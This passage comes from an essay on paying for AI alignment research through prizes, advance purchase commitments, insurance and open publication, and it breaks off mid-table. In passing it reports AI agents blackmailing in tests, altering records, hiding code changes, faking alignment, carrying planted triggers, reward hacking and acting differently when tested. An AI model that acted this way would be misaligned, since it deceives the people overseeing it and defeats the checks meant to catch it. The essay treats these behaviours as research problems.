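Deciding how large a prize should be can be even harder. Shavell and van Ypersele (2001) favour letting inventors choose between a reward and a patent, but see the government's need for information as a main difficulty with rewards. They suggest it might use sales figures. But sales are a poor measure of the value of a technique whose main benefit is a lower risk of catastrophe, and nobody can yet measure that benefit directly.

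Once an invention exists, the sponsor may also be tempted not to pay. South Carolina agreed in 1802 to buy the state rights to Eli Whitney's cotton gin for $50,000. The next year it stopped paying, sued to recover what it had already paid, and had Whitney arrested. A new legislature reversed the decision in 1804. Private sponsors can also fail to pay. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, offered up to $1.5 million for essays that changed its views on AI. The exchange collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned before the deadline for entries. A sponsor can avoid this problem by giving the prize money to an independent trustee before the contest opens.

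### Do prizes lead to more invention?

The best evidence that prizes can pay for alignment research comes from farming. The Royal Agricultural Society of England held annual competitions for new machinery between 1839 and 1939. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas found that its prizes attracted many more entries and improved the quality of patents in the same fields, and that medals had a larger effect than money. For part of the period, the society rotated its prize categories on a fixed schedule, so the timing of prizes did not depend on which fields were already advancing, which could have made them look more effective than they were. The effect on patents was especially clear in those years, and a shift of inventors from other work did not explain it.

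Khan (2015), in *Inventing Prizes*, is much less favourable to prizes. Khan studied inventors and industrial exhibitions in Britain, France and the United States, and found that prize systems run by administrators had problems in both design and practice. Khan suggests that these may be unavoidable when a committee, rather than a market, decides what an invention is worth. The two findings are compatible, because a farm society can watch a plough at work in a field, while a committee that must estimate the value of very different inventions has much less evidence.

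*Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 modern prizes. Sponsors had awarded 12, after a median of three years, and partially awarded another. Two had expired without a winner, including Google's prize for landing a privately funded craft on the Moon, and three were still open. XPRIZE, the foundation behind most of the 18, has since paid out two of those three, for surveying rainforests and for removing carbon from the air.

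This is an impressive success rate, but the list is a selection of well-known prizes, and it counts the more than 300 contests run by the website Kaggle as one. It also counts a prize as a success once it is awarded, even if nobody uses the winning entry. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, but never used the full winning system because that would have taken too much engineering work. A prize can pay for a technique that no developer adopts, unless the sponsor ties payment to adoption.

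### Alignment prizes so far

The AI Alignment Prize began in 2017, and its organisers included Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF. The first round received more than 40 entries and awarded $15,000. In the last round, in early 2019, half of the $20,000 in prize money went to *Embedded Agency*, a series by two researchers who were already employed to work on such questions and might well have written it without a prize.

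Christiano's Alignment Research Center then ran a contest in early 2022 on a single problem, eliciting latent knowledge. Entrants had to propose a way of training an AI system to report what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. For example, suppose a system guards a diamond, and a thief steals it and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera. The system may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but a person looking at the screen would see nothing wrong. The center received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for the best ideas, but none solved the problem.

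The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023 offered up to $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It received roughly a hundred entries and awarded only 11 prizes, all at the lowest level of $5,000. Google researchers soon tested a larger model on the 11 winning tasks and found that only four still showed the pattern. The prize's findings were real, but some held only for models of a certain size.

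At about the same time, *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered up to $100,000 for an entry on either corrigibility (meaning that an AI system lets people correct it or shut it down) or models that learn a different goal from the one their developers intended. The contest drew 118 entries and gave seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000.

SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), paid for tests rather than solutions. It attracted nearly 100 entries and gave $250,000 to eight winners, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. One winner, Cybench, measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, reports that the British and American governments used Cybench to test models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. This is the clearest case of a prize-winning entry being put to use. But Open Philanthropy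 appears to have funded Cybench through a grant first, so the prize may have added more publicity than research.

In 2026 the Corrigibility Research Fund began offering prizes for work already done. It planned to spend at least $200,000 that year, about half on grants and half on prizes, with $40,000 in prizes due in September and at least $60,000 in December, according to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026). Researchers do not have to apply for the prizes. In comments on the announcement, the fund's manager reported having already paid $27,000 to six researchers and set money aside for a critic of the idea. Many researchers evidently wanted money before doing the work. *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* reports more than 100 grant applications for about $2.5 million in total, of which the fund could pay $132,000 to eight applicants.

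The largest offer by far is for getting companies to inspect each other. According to *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a charity called SFC is offering $5 million to $20 million to non-government bodies that arrange such inspections. The inspectors would look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as the model escaping from a test environment or being stolen. The investor Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more if other donors give twice as much.

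| Prize | Money | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | $15,000 paid | More than 40 | Essays and papers |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | $274,000 paid | 197 | Useful ideas, no solution |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | $55,000 paid of $250,000 offered | About 100 | 11 tasks, some of which larger models overcame |
| AI Alignment Awards | Seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 | 118 | Proposals on two open problems |
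| SafeBench | $250,000 paid | Nearly 100 | Eight benchmarks, at least one in government use |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | At least $100,000 planned for prizes in 2026 | None required | Rewards for work already done |
| Inspections between companies | $5 million to $20 million offered | Open | Offer reported in October 2026 |

The five contests that ended before 2026 paid out less than $1 million in total. By comparison, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has announced £27 million for alignment research through one grant programme. The contests therefore provide little evidence of what a $50 million prize could do. They do show that small prizes attract many people, but the winners mostly produced ideas and tests, not techniques that a developer could apply immediately.

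### How would a sponsor know that a technique works?

Suppose a sponsor offers $10 million for a training method that stops models from blackmailing people in a published set of test scenarios. A team could win by training a model on many similar scenarios until it passed. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of training on older Claude models at Anthropic. The models scored higher on the test but did no better on separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better. It reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the training examples looked quite different from the test.

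A prize based only on the test score could have gone to either method. Even a real improvement on one test leaves other faults. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but newer case studies describe AI agents altering records and hiding a change to code. If a sponsor had paid for an end to blackmail and got it, its models would still have deceived people in other ways.

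**Hidden tests** make it harder for teams to tailor their entries to the test. Netflix let teams see their scores on one set of customer ratings but chose the winner using another set that it kept secret. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which closed to entries in November 2026, scored programs on data the organisers had never released. It also required the top ten teams to publish their code, so other researchers can use the results.

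Even when the test is secret, an entry can pass by luck. Suppose 100 teams enter methods that do nothing, so each team's model still misbehaves in 5% of situations. The hidden test has 200 scenarios, and a model passes if it misbehaves in no more than four. Each entry has only a 2.6% chance of passing, but there is a 93% chance that at least one of the 100 will. Testing the winner again on 200 new scenarios would catch most such flukes. The second voyage of Harrison's clock was a similar check. Rare failures are harder to rule out. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 situations, a sponsor would need to test it in about 3,000 and see no failures. Even that would not be enough if the model could tell it was being tested and behaved better as a result.

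The sponsor must also hide the test from the company whose model it is testing. An evaluator normally sends its questions to the company's computers, where the company could read them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which an outside group tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google could not see, though the method still required some trust in Google.

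Sponsors can also plant a fault in a model and pay whoever finds it. They know the answer, so judging is easy. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. Poser, a SafeBench winner described in *AISN #53*, contains 324 pairs of models, each with one honest model and one that only pretends to be aligned. Researchers try to tell them apart by examining their internal workings. A method that finds planted faults may miss those that arise by accident in training, so these contests provide better evidence about a detection tool than about a model's safety.

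**Expert juries** can reward work that no test measures. The Alignment Research Center judged proposals by looking for a situation in which each would fail, which gave entrants a specific reason for the verdict. Most juries have less evidence to judge by. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging an AI safety contest with 234 entries, where the organisers expected judges to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report. At 25 minutes each, reading every entry once would take nearly 100 hours. Schipper used a script to check for consistency and found that his standard had slipped by three-quarters of a level.

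Juries also need the respect of the people they judge. When AI Alignment Awards announced that students would do the first round of judging on 500-word summaries, some researchers warned that machine learning experts would not take it seriously. OscarD (2026) warns in *AI safety prizes* that entrants may learn to write what the judges like. OscarD doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment precisely enough for a technical prize, and suggests that a panel of researchers with different views could instead award a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, if they agreed with great confidence that the problem was solved. Such a prize would do little for the many smaller improvements needed along the way. OscarD thinks prizes suit hardware better, because engineers can state exactly what a device must do, such as stop a data centre from training new models. IFP, an American think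 tank, likewise recommends prizes for technology to verify how people are using AI.

**Paying years later** lets a sponsor see whether a technique still works on more capable models. OscarD adds that a philanthropist with fast-growing investments could pay more by waiting, and that AI may be able to help with the judging by then. But researchers or their backers have to wait too, and if investors demand 20% a year for the risk, they will want about $6.2 million after ten years for every $1 million they put in, even if the team is certain to win. If the sponsor's money grows at 10% a year, $1 million becomes only $2.6 million in that time. Waiting is cheaper for the sponsor only if its money grows faster than the return investors demand.

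A shorter wait may be enough, because developers replace their models often. A sponsor could pay 30% of a prize when a method passes a hidden test, and the rest if it also works on models released over the next two years. The first payment would fund the team during the wait, and the second would discourage methods that work only on today's models.

### Who can afford to compete?

Prizes favour people who can pay for their own research. The team that won the $10 million Ansari X Prize for private spaceflight in 2004 spent more than $20 million, which came from Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft. Few alignment researchers have such a backer. A university team with a one-in-five chance of winning $1 million would win $200,000 on average, so it won't spend $400,000 on computing to enter.

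The sponsor could hold the contest in two stages. It might ask for short proposals, give the teams with the five best ones $400,000 of computing each, and then pay the winner $1 million, for a total of $3 million. The Corrigibility Research Fund does something similar on a smaller scale, offering grants to start projects and prizes for good results. It also hopes investors will pay researchers now in return for a share of any prize they later win.

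Competition for a prize can also discourage teams from sharing early results, failed experiments and useful tools before the deadline. Several teams may then waste money on the same approach that doesn't work. OscarD suggests smaller prizes along the way for partial results and promising failures, provided the teams publish them.

Outsiders can't try a new way of training frontier models at full scale without help from a frontier developer, which has the computing power. But the prizes offered so far are too small to change what these developers do. At its revenue for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $250,000, the whole SafeBench prize fund, about every two minutes. Prizes of this size are better suited to work that outsiders can do cheaply, such as designing tests, finding faults in open models and developing theory.

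The offer for inspections between companies deals with this by bringing in a developer as a contractor. An independent body would lead each inspection and hire one frontier developer to use its own staff, computing power and AI models to help examine another. The company under inspection would still have to agree.

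## Can a promise to buy in advance pay for alignment research?

An advance market commitment pays only as customers buy the product, usually by adding a fixed sum to the price until a fund runs out. A prize, by contrast, can reward an invention that nobody uses, as Netflix's did. Sponsors have made advance market commitments for vaccines and for removing carbon from the air, but apparently not yet for an alignment technique.

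### Why the price comes first

Michael Kremer, the economist who proposed patent buyouts, developed the idea with Rachel Glennerster in 2004. They had in mind diseases such as malaria, which mostly affect people too poor to be a profitable market for drug companies.

Besides poverty, the buyer's bargaining power can also discourage investment. Suppose a company spends $500 million on research and a factory, and can then make each dose for $2. An aid agency that buys for dozens of countries can offer $2.10. The company will accept, because the $500 million is already spent and a small profit is better than none. A company that foresees this won't build the factory. This is another case of hold-up, this time by the buyer. A sponsor can prevent it by fixing the price before the company invests.

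The customer should usually pay something too. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, point out that nobody can write a complete specification years before a product exists. A vaccine might pass every test and still need colder storage than a rural clinic has. Kremer and colleagues call the customer's payment "a sort of 'kill switch'" because a country that must pay a small share of the price will turn that vaccine down, and the sponsor then owes nothing.

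### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year. Italy pledged $635 million, the United Kingdom $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the foundation $50 million each, according to Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019. Gavi, an international organisation that helps poorer countries get vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009 for 73 countries.

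Gavi expected these countries to need 200 million doses a year. A company that promised 30 million a year for ten years, or 15% of the need, secured 15% of the fund, which was $225 million. It earned $7.00 a dose until that money ran out and at most $3.50 afterwards. Gavi's general funds and the countries paid the basic $3.50, and the company's share of the fund paid the other $3.50, which was enough for about 64 million of its 300 million doses.

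The link to promised supply was important because a plain subsidy would have given a company little reason to build a larger factory. At $3.50 a dose, a single supplier could have collected the whole $1.5 billion by selling 43 million doses a year for ten years. A factory twice the size would have collected the same total in five years.

GSK and Pfizer signed the first contracts in March 2010, and Nicaragua introduced the vaccine that December. By the end of 2019, 60 of the 73 countries were using it, and yearly purchases had grown from 7 million doses to 161 million. Pfizer's price had fallen to $2.90, and in 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply a new vaccine at $2.00.

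*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. At the initial prices, they cost about $83 per year of healthy life gained, which is very cheap for a public health measure.

### How much of this did the commitment cause?

The vaccines saved those lives, but some children would have received them without the scheme. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design it, acknowledge that nobody knows when the vaccines would otherwise have arrived, or at what price.

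The commitment did little for research. Two suitable vaccines were already in late-stage trials when the sponsors chose the disease. *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020), from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, adds that an earlier pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but poor countries lacked it because of its price. Gavi's first evaluation of results found "very little influence" on the speed of development, and its final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated new vaccines. The commitment did lead the companies to produce multi-dose vials, which were cheaper to supply.

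The evidence on use is better. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without a commitment. Use of the pneumococcal vaccine in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster. If its use had spread only as fast as the rotavirus vaccine's, 67 million fewer infants would have received it.

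This comparison is with just one other vaccine, and *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews, recommends checking how robust the estimates are. Gavi's final evaluation also suggests that demand might have been high anyway, because the disease killed so many children. But the commitment could have been worth its cost even if it didn't cause most of the benefit. If only a tenth of the 700,000 lives depended on it, the $1.24 billion that sponsors had paid out by 2019 comes to less than $18,000 a life, on top of the basic price of the doses.

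MSF objects that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK, and that shortages from 2012 to 2014 meant an estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine. Gavi's first evaluation concludes that shortages did persist, but would have lasted longer without the commitment.

MSF also considers $3.50 too high. Kremer and colleagues answer that offering too little would have been the worse mistake, because children would have gone without the vaccine if a company had refused. By their calculation, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4% risk that a company would refuse the lower price. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less.

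### Vaccines in a hurry and carbon removal

In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed combined advance purchases with direct funding. The government committed about $29 billion to seven COVID-19 vaccine makers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). Pfizer's $12 billion was entirely for purchases. Under its first contract, the government would pay nearly $2 billion for 100 million doses if the regulator authorised the vaccine. Moderna and others also received money for development, and the government paid for some manufacturing before trials had shown whether the vaccines worked.

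The speed of these vaccines is therefore weak evidence for purchase promises alone. Pfizer's contract also did not test whether customers would choose the vaccine, because the government had agreed to take the doses itself. A sponsor that pays only for results may also see little of the work. According to NPR (2021), the contract required so little reporting that officials did not know how many doses to expect in late 2020. Pfizer says it was fully transparent.

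Frontier, a fund started in 2022 by companies that want to remove carbon dioxide from the air, supports technology at a much earlier stage. Frontier says in *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) that it has raised its total commitment to $1.8 billion. Its buyers include Google, Stripe and Anthropic. Most of the money goes into contracts that pay only when a supplier removes the carbon. Young companies can't wait that long, so Frontier offers them between $250,000 and $1.5 million, partly or wholly upfront.

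By October 2026 the fund had contracted to buy 1.84 million tons for $679 million, or about $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress* (2026). Suppliers had delivered about 92,000 tons, 5% of the total. The number of companies in the field has grown from about a dozen to hundreds since 2022, though other buyers and new laws have contributed.

When Frontier began, no independent registry could certify that a company had permanently removed a ton of carbon, but such registries now exist. A sponsor of alignment techniques might similarly have to help develop the measurements its contracts depend on.

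### A commitment for an alignment technique

In the earlier example, a technique costs $50 million to invent. Two developers value it at $30 million each and a third at $10 million. Suppose a sponsor promises the inventor $15 million for each developer that adopts the technique, and each developer pays the inventor another $5 million. If all three adopt it, the inventor earns $60 million and covers the cost. The third developer gains $5 million after paying, so it adopts a technique that a patent holder would have priced above $10 million.

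| Arrangement | Inventor earns | Sponsor pays | Who uses the technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patent with a $30 million fee | $60 million | Nothing | Two developers |
| Prize of $60 million, free use | $60 million | $60 million | Perhaps all three, but the prize does not depend on it |
| Commitment of $15 million per developer | $60 million | $45 million | All three |

If only two developers adopt the technique, the inventor earns $40 million, which doesn't cover its costs. The inventor therefore has a strong reason to send engineers to help the third developer adopt it. Neither a patent pledge nor an ordinary prize provides that incentive.

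The sponsor would have to pay more for uncertain research. If the project has only a 50% chance of success, the inventor must receive $100 million when it succeeds to break even on average. The sponsor must then promise about $28.3 million per developer, or $85 million in total. That is still much less than the $200 million that full adoption is worth to the public. But a small laboratory might not be able to risk $50 million on a project that is as likely to fail as to succeed. Kremer and colleagues intend commitments to supplement grants rather than replace them, and even the Serum Institute received substantial direct funding for its vaccine.

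### What could go wrong

For the vaccines, an independent committee checked each product against a published list of minimum characteristics. Nobody has an equally reliable list for alignment, and a developer can train a model to pass a known test without making it safer in other situations.

The sponsor must also check that developers use the technique. Doses are easy to count, but a training method leaves few traces visible to outsiders. An inventor could secretly give a developer $8 million to pay the $5 million fee and sign a form. The developer would be $3 million better off, the inventor would keep $12 million, and the technique might never be used. With only three customers, such deals are easy to arrange. The sponsor would need auditors who could inspect training records, and developers would be reluctant to let them in.

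Counting developers is a crude measure of use because it rewards an inventor equally for protecting a small company's chatbot and for protecting one of the most capable models in the world. A payment based on the computing power behind the protected models would direct the inventor's effort to the systems where failure could do the most harm.

Inventors also need to trust the sponsor. The model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* puts the money in an escrow account, where the sponsor can't use it for anything else. Without that restriction, the promise may give a company no reason to invest. The vaccine sponsors had paid in $1.47 billion of their $1.5 billion by the end of 2019. But *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that they moved the remaining money to a COVID-19 fund in June 2020, two days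 after the Serum Institute signed its contract. The amount was about $187 million, based on MSF's figures. Existing contracts continued, and a pandemic was a good reason to change plans, but companies still developing pneumococcal vaccines lost their chance at the subsidy.

An alignment technique may be out of date by the time the sponsor pays. Vaccine makers could sign ten-year contracts, but AI models change much faster. To avoid paying for obsolete methods, the sponsor could divide its $15 million per developer into three payments of $5 million, one for each new generation of models that uses the technique. If a better technique replaced it after the first generation, the inventor would earn only $30 million and lose $20 million. An inventor that expected this would demand a higher price. A government can usually bear the risk of obsolescence more easily than a small laboratory.

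The safety tax may be the hardest obstacle. After paying its $5 million share, the third developer could still accept a safety tax of $4 million. It could not accept one of $15 million, and in that case the inventor would lose money. The sponsor could pay the developer as well as the inventor. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives some support for this in a model of developers racing each other. In the model, when developers' beliefs about the cost of safety differ enough, a subsidy improves overall safety more if it goes to a developer that thinks safety is expensive than to one that thinks it is cheap. In practice, this would give every developer a reason to exaggerate the cost.

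### Governments and insurers as sources of demand

A government can create demand without a special fund by buying only AI systems that meet a safety standard. Suppose the third developer would lose $5 million by adopting the technique but earns $20 million a year from government customers. The developer would adopt it to keep those customers.

Such a rule reaches only companies that want government business, and a developer could sell a safer version to the government while leaving its other products unchanged. The rule also doesn't pay the inventor directly. It could let an inventor with a patent charge more, but the fee could become excessive, as can happen with any standard that requires a patented method. Procurement is therefore a better way to spread an existing technique than to pay for a new one.

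Ordinary business customers also create demand for safety. In Tsoy's model, companies that build products on an AI system will pay more for a safer one, and competition between them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. Audits and fines can increase that investment without public subsidies, though they may slow the adoption of AI. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, which customers are least likely to pay to prevent.

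Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing large losses. They can charge careless customers more, refuse to cover them, or pay for safety research themselves. But insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay, and insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurance would reduce catastrophic risks most if the law required the main developers to insure against them, ideally through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together.

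Such an insurer could pay for research that no developer would fund alone. In the earlier example, a technique costing $100 million was worth $70 million to the three developers and $200 million to the public. If courts made developers pay for a quarter of the public's losses, the technique would save their shared insurer $50 million in claims. Adding the developers' own $70 million brings the total to $120 million, which is more than the technique costs. This works only for losses that an insurer could survive and courts could make it pay, which excludes human extinction.

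An earlier proposal by Trout, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), would have the government insure developers against the largest losses and use their fees to support safety research. Developers would choose projects and contribute to them, and the government would top up the money by a formula called quadratic funding. If developers contribute $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, the project receives

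$$(\sqrt{c_1}+\sqrt{c_2}+\sqrt{c_3})^2$$

If three developers contribute $4 million each, the government adds $24 million, for a total of $36 million. The government adds nothing to a single contribution of $12 million. The formula therefore favours research that several developers want but each would otherwise leave to the others. A company could cheat by splitting its $12 million among three false names and collecting the full $36 million, so the proposal calls for defences against fraud and collusion.

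### Proposals so far

Few people have proposed advance market commitments for AI safety, and none of the proposals is a detailed plan for an alignment technique.

The closest proposal to a promise to buy alignment research in advance is *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024). It recommended that the British government spend £50 million on rewards for technology that makes AI safer and more reliable, and seek matching money from private donors. Alignment is one of the five areas it lists, and advance market commitments are one of several possible rewards, alongside prizes and milestone payments. It proposed a study to determine which reward suited which technology. Its only detailed example is a £10 million prize for ways to verify facts about a model without revealing private information. It also recommended safety standards in public procurement.

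*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) made a similar case in the United States. It proposes advance commitments for research with clear technical milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training large models, and fast grants for more fundamental research. A secure cluster protects a model from theft but doesn't make it behave as intended.

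A reader commented on Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* that a group was "thinking about" such a commitment for AI safety credits, but did not explain what a credit would be.

Public funding for alignment has so far mostly been through grants. The UK's AISI, for example, gave £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of less than £500,000 each. Grants suit early research, when nobody can yet describe the product that a sponsor would promise to buy.

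A tool for monitoring AI agents would be a better candidate for a first commitment. Several companies could build one with existing methods, auditors could check its logs to see how often developers used it, and customers could tell whether it interfered with their work. The sponsor could pay for each month of use on a frontier developer's main products and stop paying if the tool failed a new set of hidden tests.

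## What does free publication achieve, and who pays for it?

Most alignment techniques reach other developers without a licence, a prize or a promise to buy. Someone pays for the research, the researchers post a paper and often the code, and anyone may build on the work. Some of the best evidence on how this kind of access affects later research comes from studies of scientists' access to laboratory mice.

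### Mice that became easier to use

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering mice for research. One produced Onco mice, which carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer. The other, Cre-lox, let scientists turn off a gene in a particular organ. DuPont's licence required scientists to report their progress every year, restricted them from sharing mice freely with colleagues, and gave DuPont a share of the income from any product they developed. A scientist could try to engineer a new mouse instead, but that took at least 18 months and might still infringe the patents.

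The US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to relax these terms for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Onco mice a year later. Academic scientists then got a free, simple licence, and DuPont gave up its claim on their later discoveries. The Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit that already supplied Onco mice, began supplying Cre-lox mice too.

*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2008) used citations to measure the effect of the agreements. Scientists normally describe a new mouse in an article, which later users of the mouse cite. The study followed citations to 2,223 such articles until 2006. About a tenth described mice covered by the agreements. Most of the rest described "knock-out" mice, which were also patented, but the University of Utah, which owned the patent, never enforced it. Comparing the two groups separates the effect of the agreements from that of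 the growing popularity of mouse genetics.

The agreements raised yearly citations by about 21%. The increase was 15% up to 2003 and 32% from 2004 to 2006, so it was more than a brief rush by scientists who had been waiting. Much of it came from newcomers. For Cre-lox mice, citations by senior scientists who had not cited the article before rose by 25%, while citations by earlier users did not rise. The number of papers that linked a mouse to a new keyword also rose by 25%, but the number with only familiar keywords did not change significantly.

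The effect differed between the two kinds of mice. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get. Once they were easier to get, citations to them rose by 78% in basic research journals and fell by 21% in applied journals. Scientists could already get Onco mice, but DuPont might claim part of any product developed with them. Once that threat was gone, citations in applied journals rose by 56%, while those in basic journals did not change significantly. A company that publishes an alignment method but keeps a claim on commercial uses might therefore find that many researchers study the method but few businesses adopt it.

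The figures depend on the sample and the method. In *Économie de la science*, a lecture on the same research, Aghion (2016) used a slightly smaller sample and put the overall increase at 30%. When the analysis included a separate underlying trend for the affected mice, the immediate increase was about 15%, and the effect then grew by about 5% a year.

Openness may help because academics choose their own projects. Suppose the scientist who has an idea has a 40% chance of wanting to develop it, and the work then has a 50% chance of succeeding. If only that scientist can work on the idea, its chance of success is 20%. If the idea is public, and another scientist takes it up half the time when the first one doesn't, the chance rises to 35%.

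Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) also found no decline in the creation of new mice, even though openness meant that scientists could earn less from them. But universities and public grants pay for much of this work, so its creators depend less on licence income than a company would. The study does not cover how to finance the original invention. An earlier draft (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) states this limit and mentions public subsidies and patent buyouts as possible answers.

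The agreements covered only academic research, and just 2.5% of the citing papers came entirely from private companies. Like the study of Celera's genes, the results therefore support the conclusion that easier access leads to more follow-on research, but they provide little evidence on whether companies will put a free method into their products.

### What a publisher gets in return

Researchers publish partly for credit, which helps them find their next job. Companies that want to hire them have to take this into account, as Apple found when it kept its machine-learning research secret. Publishing also stops competitors from patenting the same method later.

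A company can also learn from outsiders who check and extend its work. In early 2025 a group of mostly outside researchers found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code made it behave badly in unrelated conversations, a problem they called emergent misalignment. OpenAI then looked for the cause inside its models and found that further training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect. OpenAI learned of the problem because it had let customers train its model, and others paid for the research that found it.

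These rewards go mostly to new ideas. A researcher gets far less credit for listing 20 details that make someone else's method work, or for answering a small developer's questions about it. Free publication therefore tends to spread ideas better than it spreads know-how.

### From one paper to almost every chatbot

RLHF took about five years to go from its first paper to a mass product. The 2017 experiments used games and simulated robots. In 2019 an OpenAI team applied the method to language models and published its code. In 2020 another OpenAI team used it to train models to summarise online posts, and released about 65,000 of the human comparisons between summaries.

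The commercial value of RLHF became clear in January 2022, when OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with it to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Anthropic described its own version that April and released more than 160,000 human comparisons of model answers. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and within months other companies were rushing to offer similar products.

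Researchers elsewhere then made the method cheaper. In May 2023 a group at Stanford University published direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor practice by trial and error. It calculates each answer's score from the chatbot itself:

$$R=\beta\times\ln\frac{\text{chance that the chatbot now gives this answer}}{\text{chance that it gave this answer before training}}$$

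The developer chooses $\beta$, which controls how far the chatbot may move from its starting point. The scores then go into the 2017 paper's formula for human preferences. Suppose $\beta$ is 1, and training has made answer A twice as likely as before and answer B half as likely. The formula gives a $2/(2+0.5)$, or 80%, chance that a person prefers A. Training adjusts the chatbot until such predictions fit the choices people made.

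By October 2023, a small team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and data, had used DPO to train a chatbot called Zephyr. It used AI-generated preferences, so it did not have to pay people for new comparisons, and the DPO training took only a few hours. A patent on RLHF might have prevented this work, or at least delayed it while the team looked for a licence.

RLHF is an unusually favourable case, though. It spread slowly while it was mainly a safety method and quickly once companies saw that it improved their products. A technique with a high safety tax would be in much less demand.

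### What developers release now

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is as free to reuse as Anthropic's constitution. Both carry a Creative Commons CC0 notice, which waives the owner's copyright as far as the law allows. OpenAI has used this notice since February 2025.

Researchers have also released many tools for finding misbehaviour. Several deal with reward hacking, in which an AI agent passes a task's checks in a way that defeats the task's purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in a set of coding tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent takes one. All the tasks and the records of the agents' actions are public.

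Meta released a harder test called HackBench in October 2026. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes its records of 169 runs by AI research agents, 41 with real cheating and 128 with cheating that the researchers inserted. Models had to find the dishonest commands, often only one among hundreds, in records that were typically more than a million characters long. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A detector would get about that score if it found 60% of the dishonest commands and 70% of the commands it flagged were dishonest.

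Hugging Face started its Open Alignment Initiative in September 2026, so open alignment work also has support from a company that many small developers already use. But developers often need more than what is released for free.

| Release | What anyone may use | What a developer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec | The text | A way to train a model to follow it |
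| Petri | Code and test scenarios | A way to fix the faults it finds |
| Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench | Tasks and records of agents' actions | A way to stop the cheating |
| HackBench | 169 records with the cheating marked | A more reliable detector |

Companies have become more secretive about training itself. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used RLHF but gave almost no details of the training, citing both competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules. According to current and former researchers, the company delayed generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months and required researchers to convince more colleagues before they could publish.

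A six-month delay is much shorter than a 20-year patent, but frontier developers may release a new model or two in that time. The reported rule was not aimed at alignment research, and DeepMind still publishes a lot of it. Methods that make models both safer and more useful are the most likely to be delayed, because competitors would gain the most from them.

### Why do some models cheat so much more than others?

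Developers with access to the same papers differ enormously in how well they stop their models from cheating, which suggests that publishing is not enough. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

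| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
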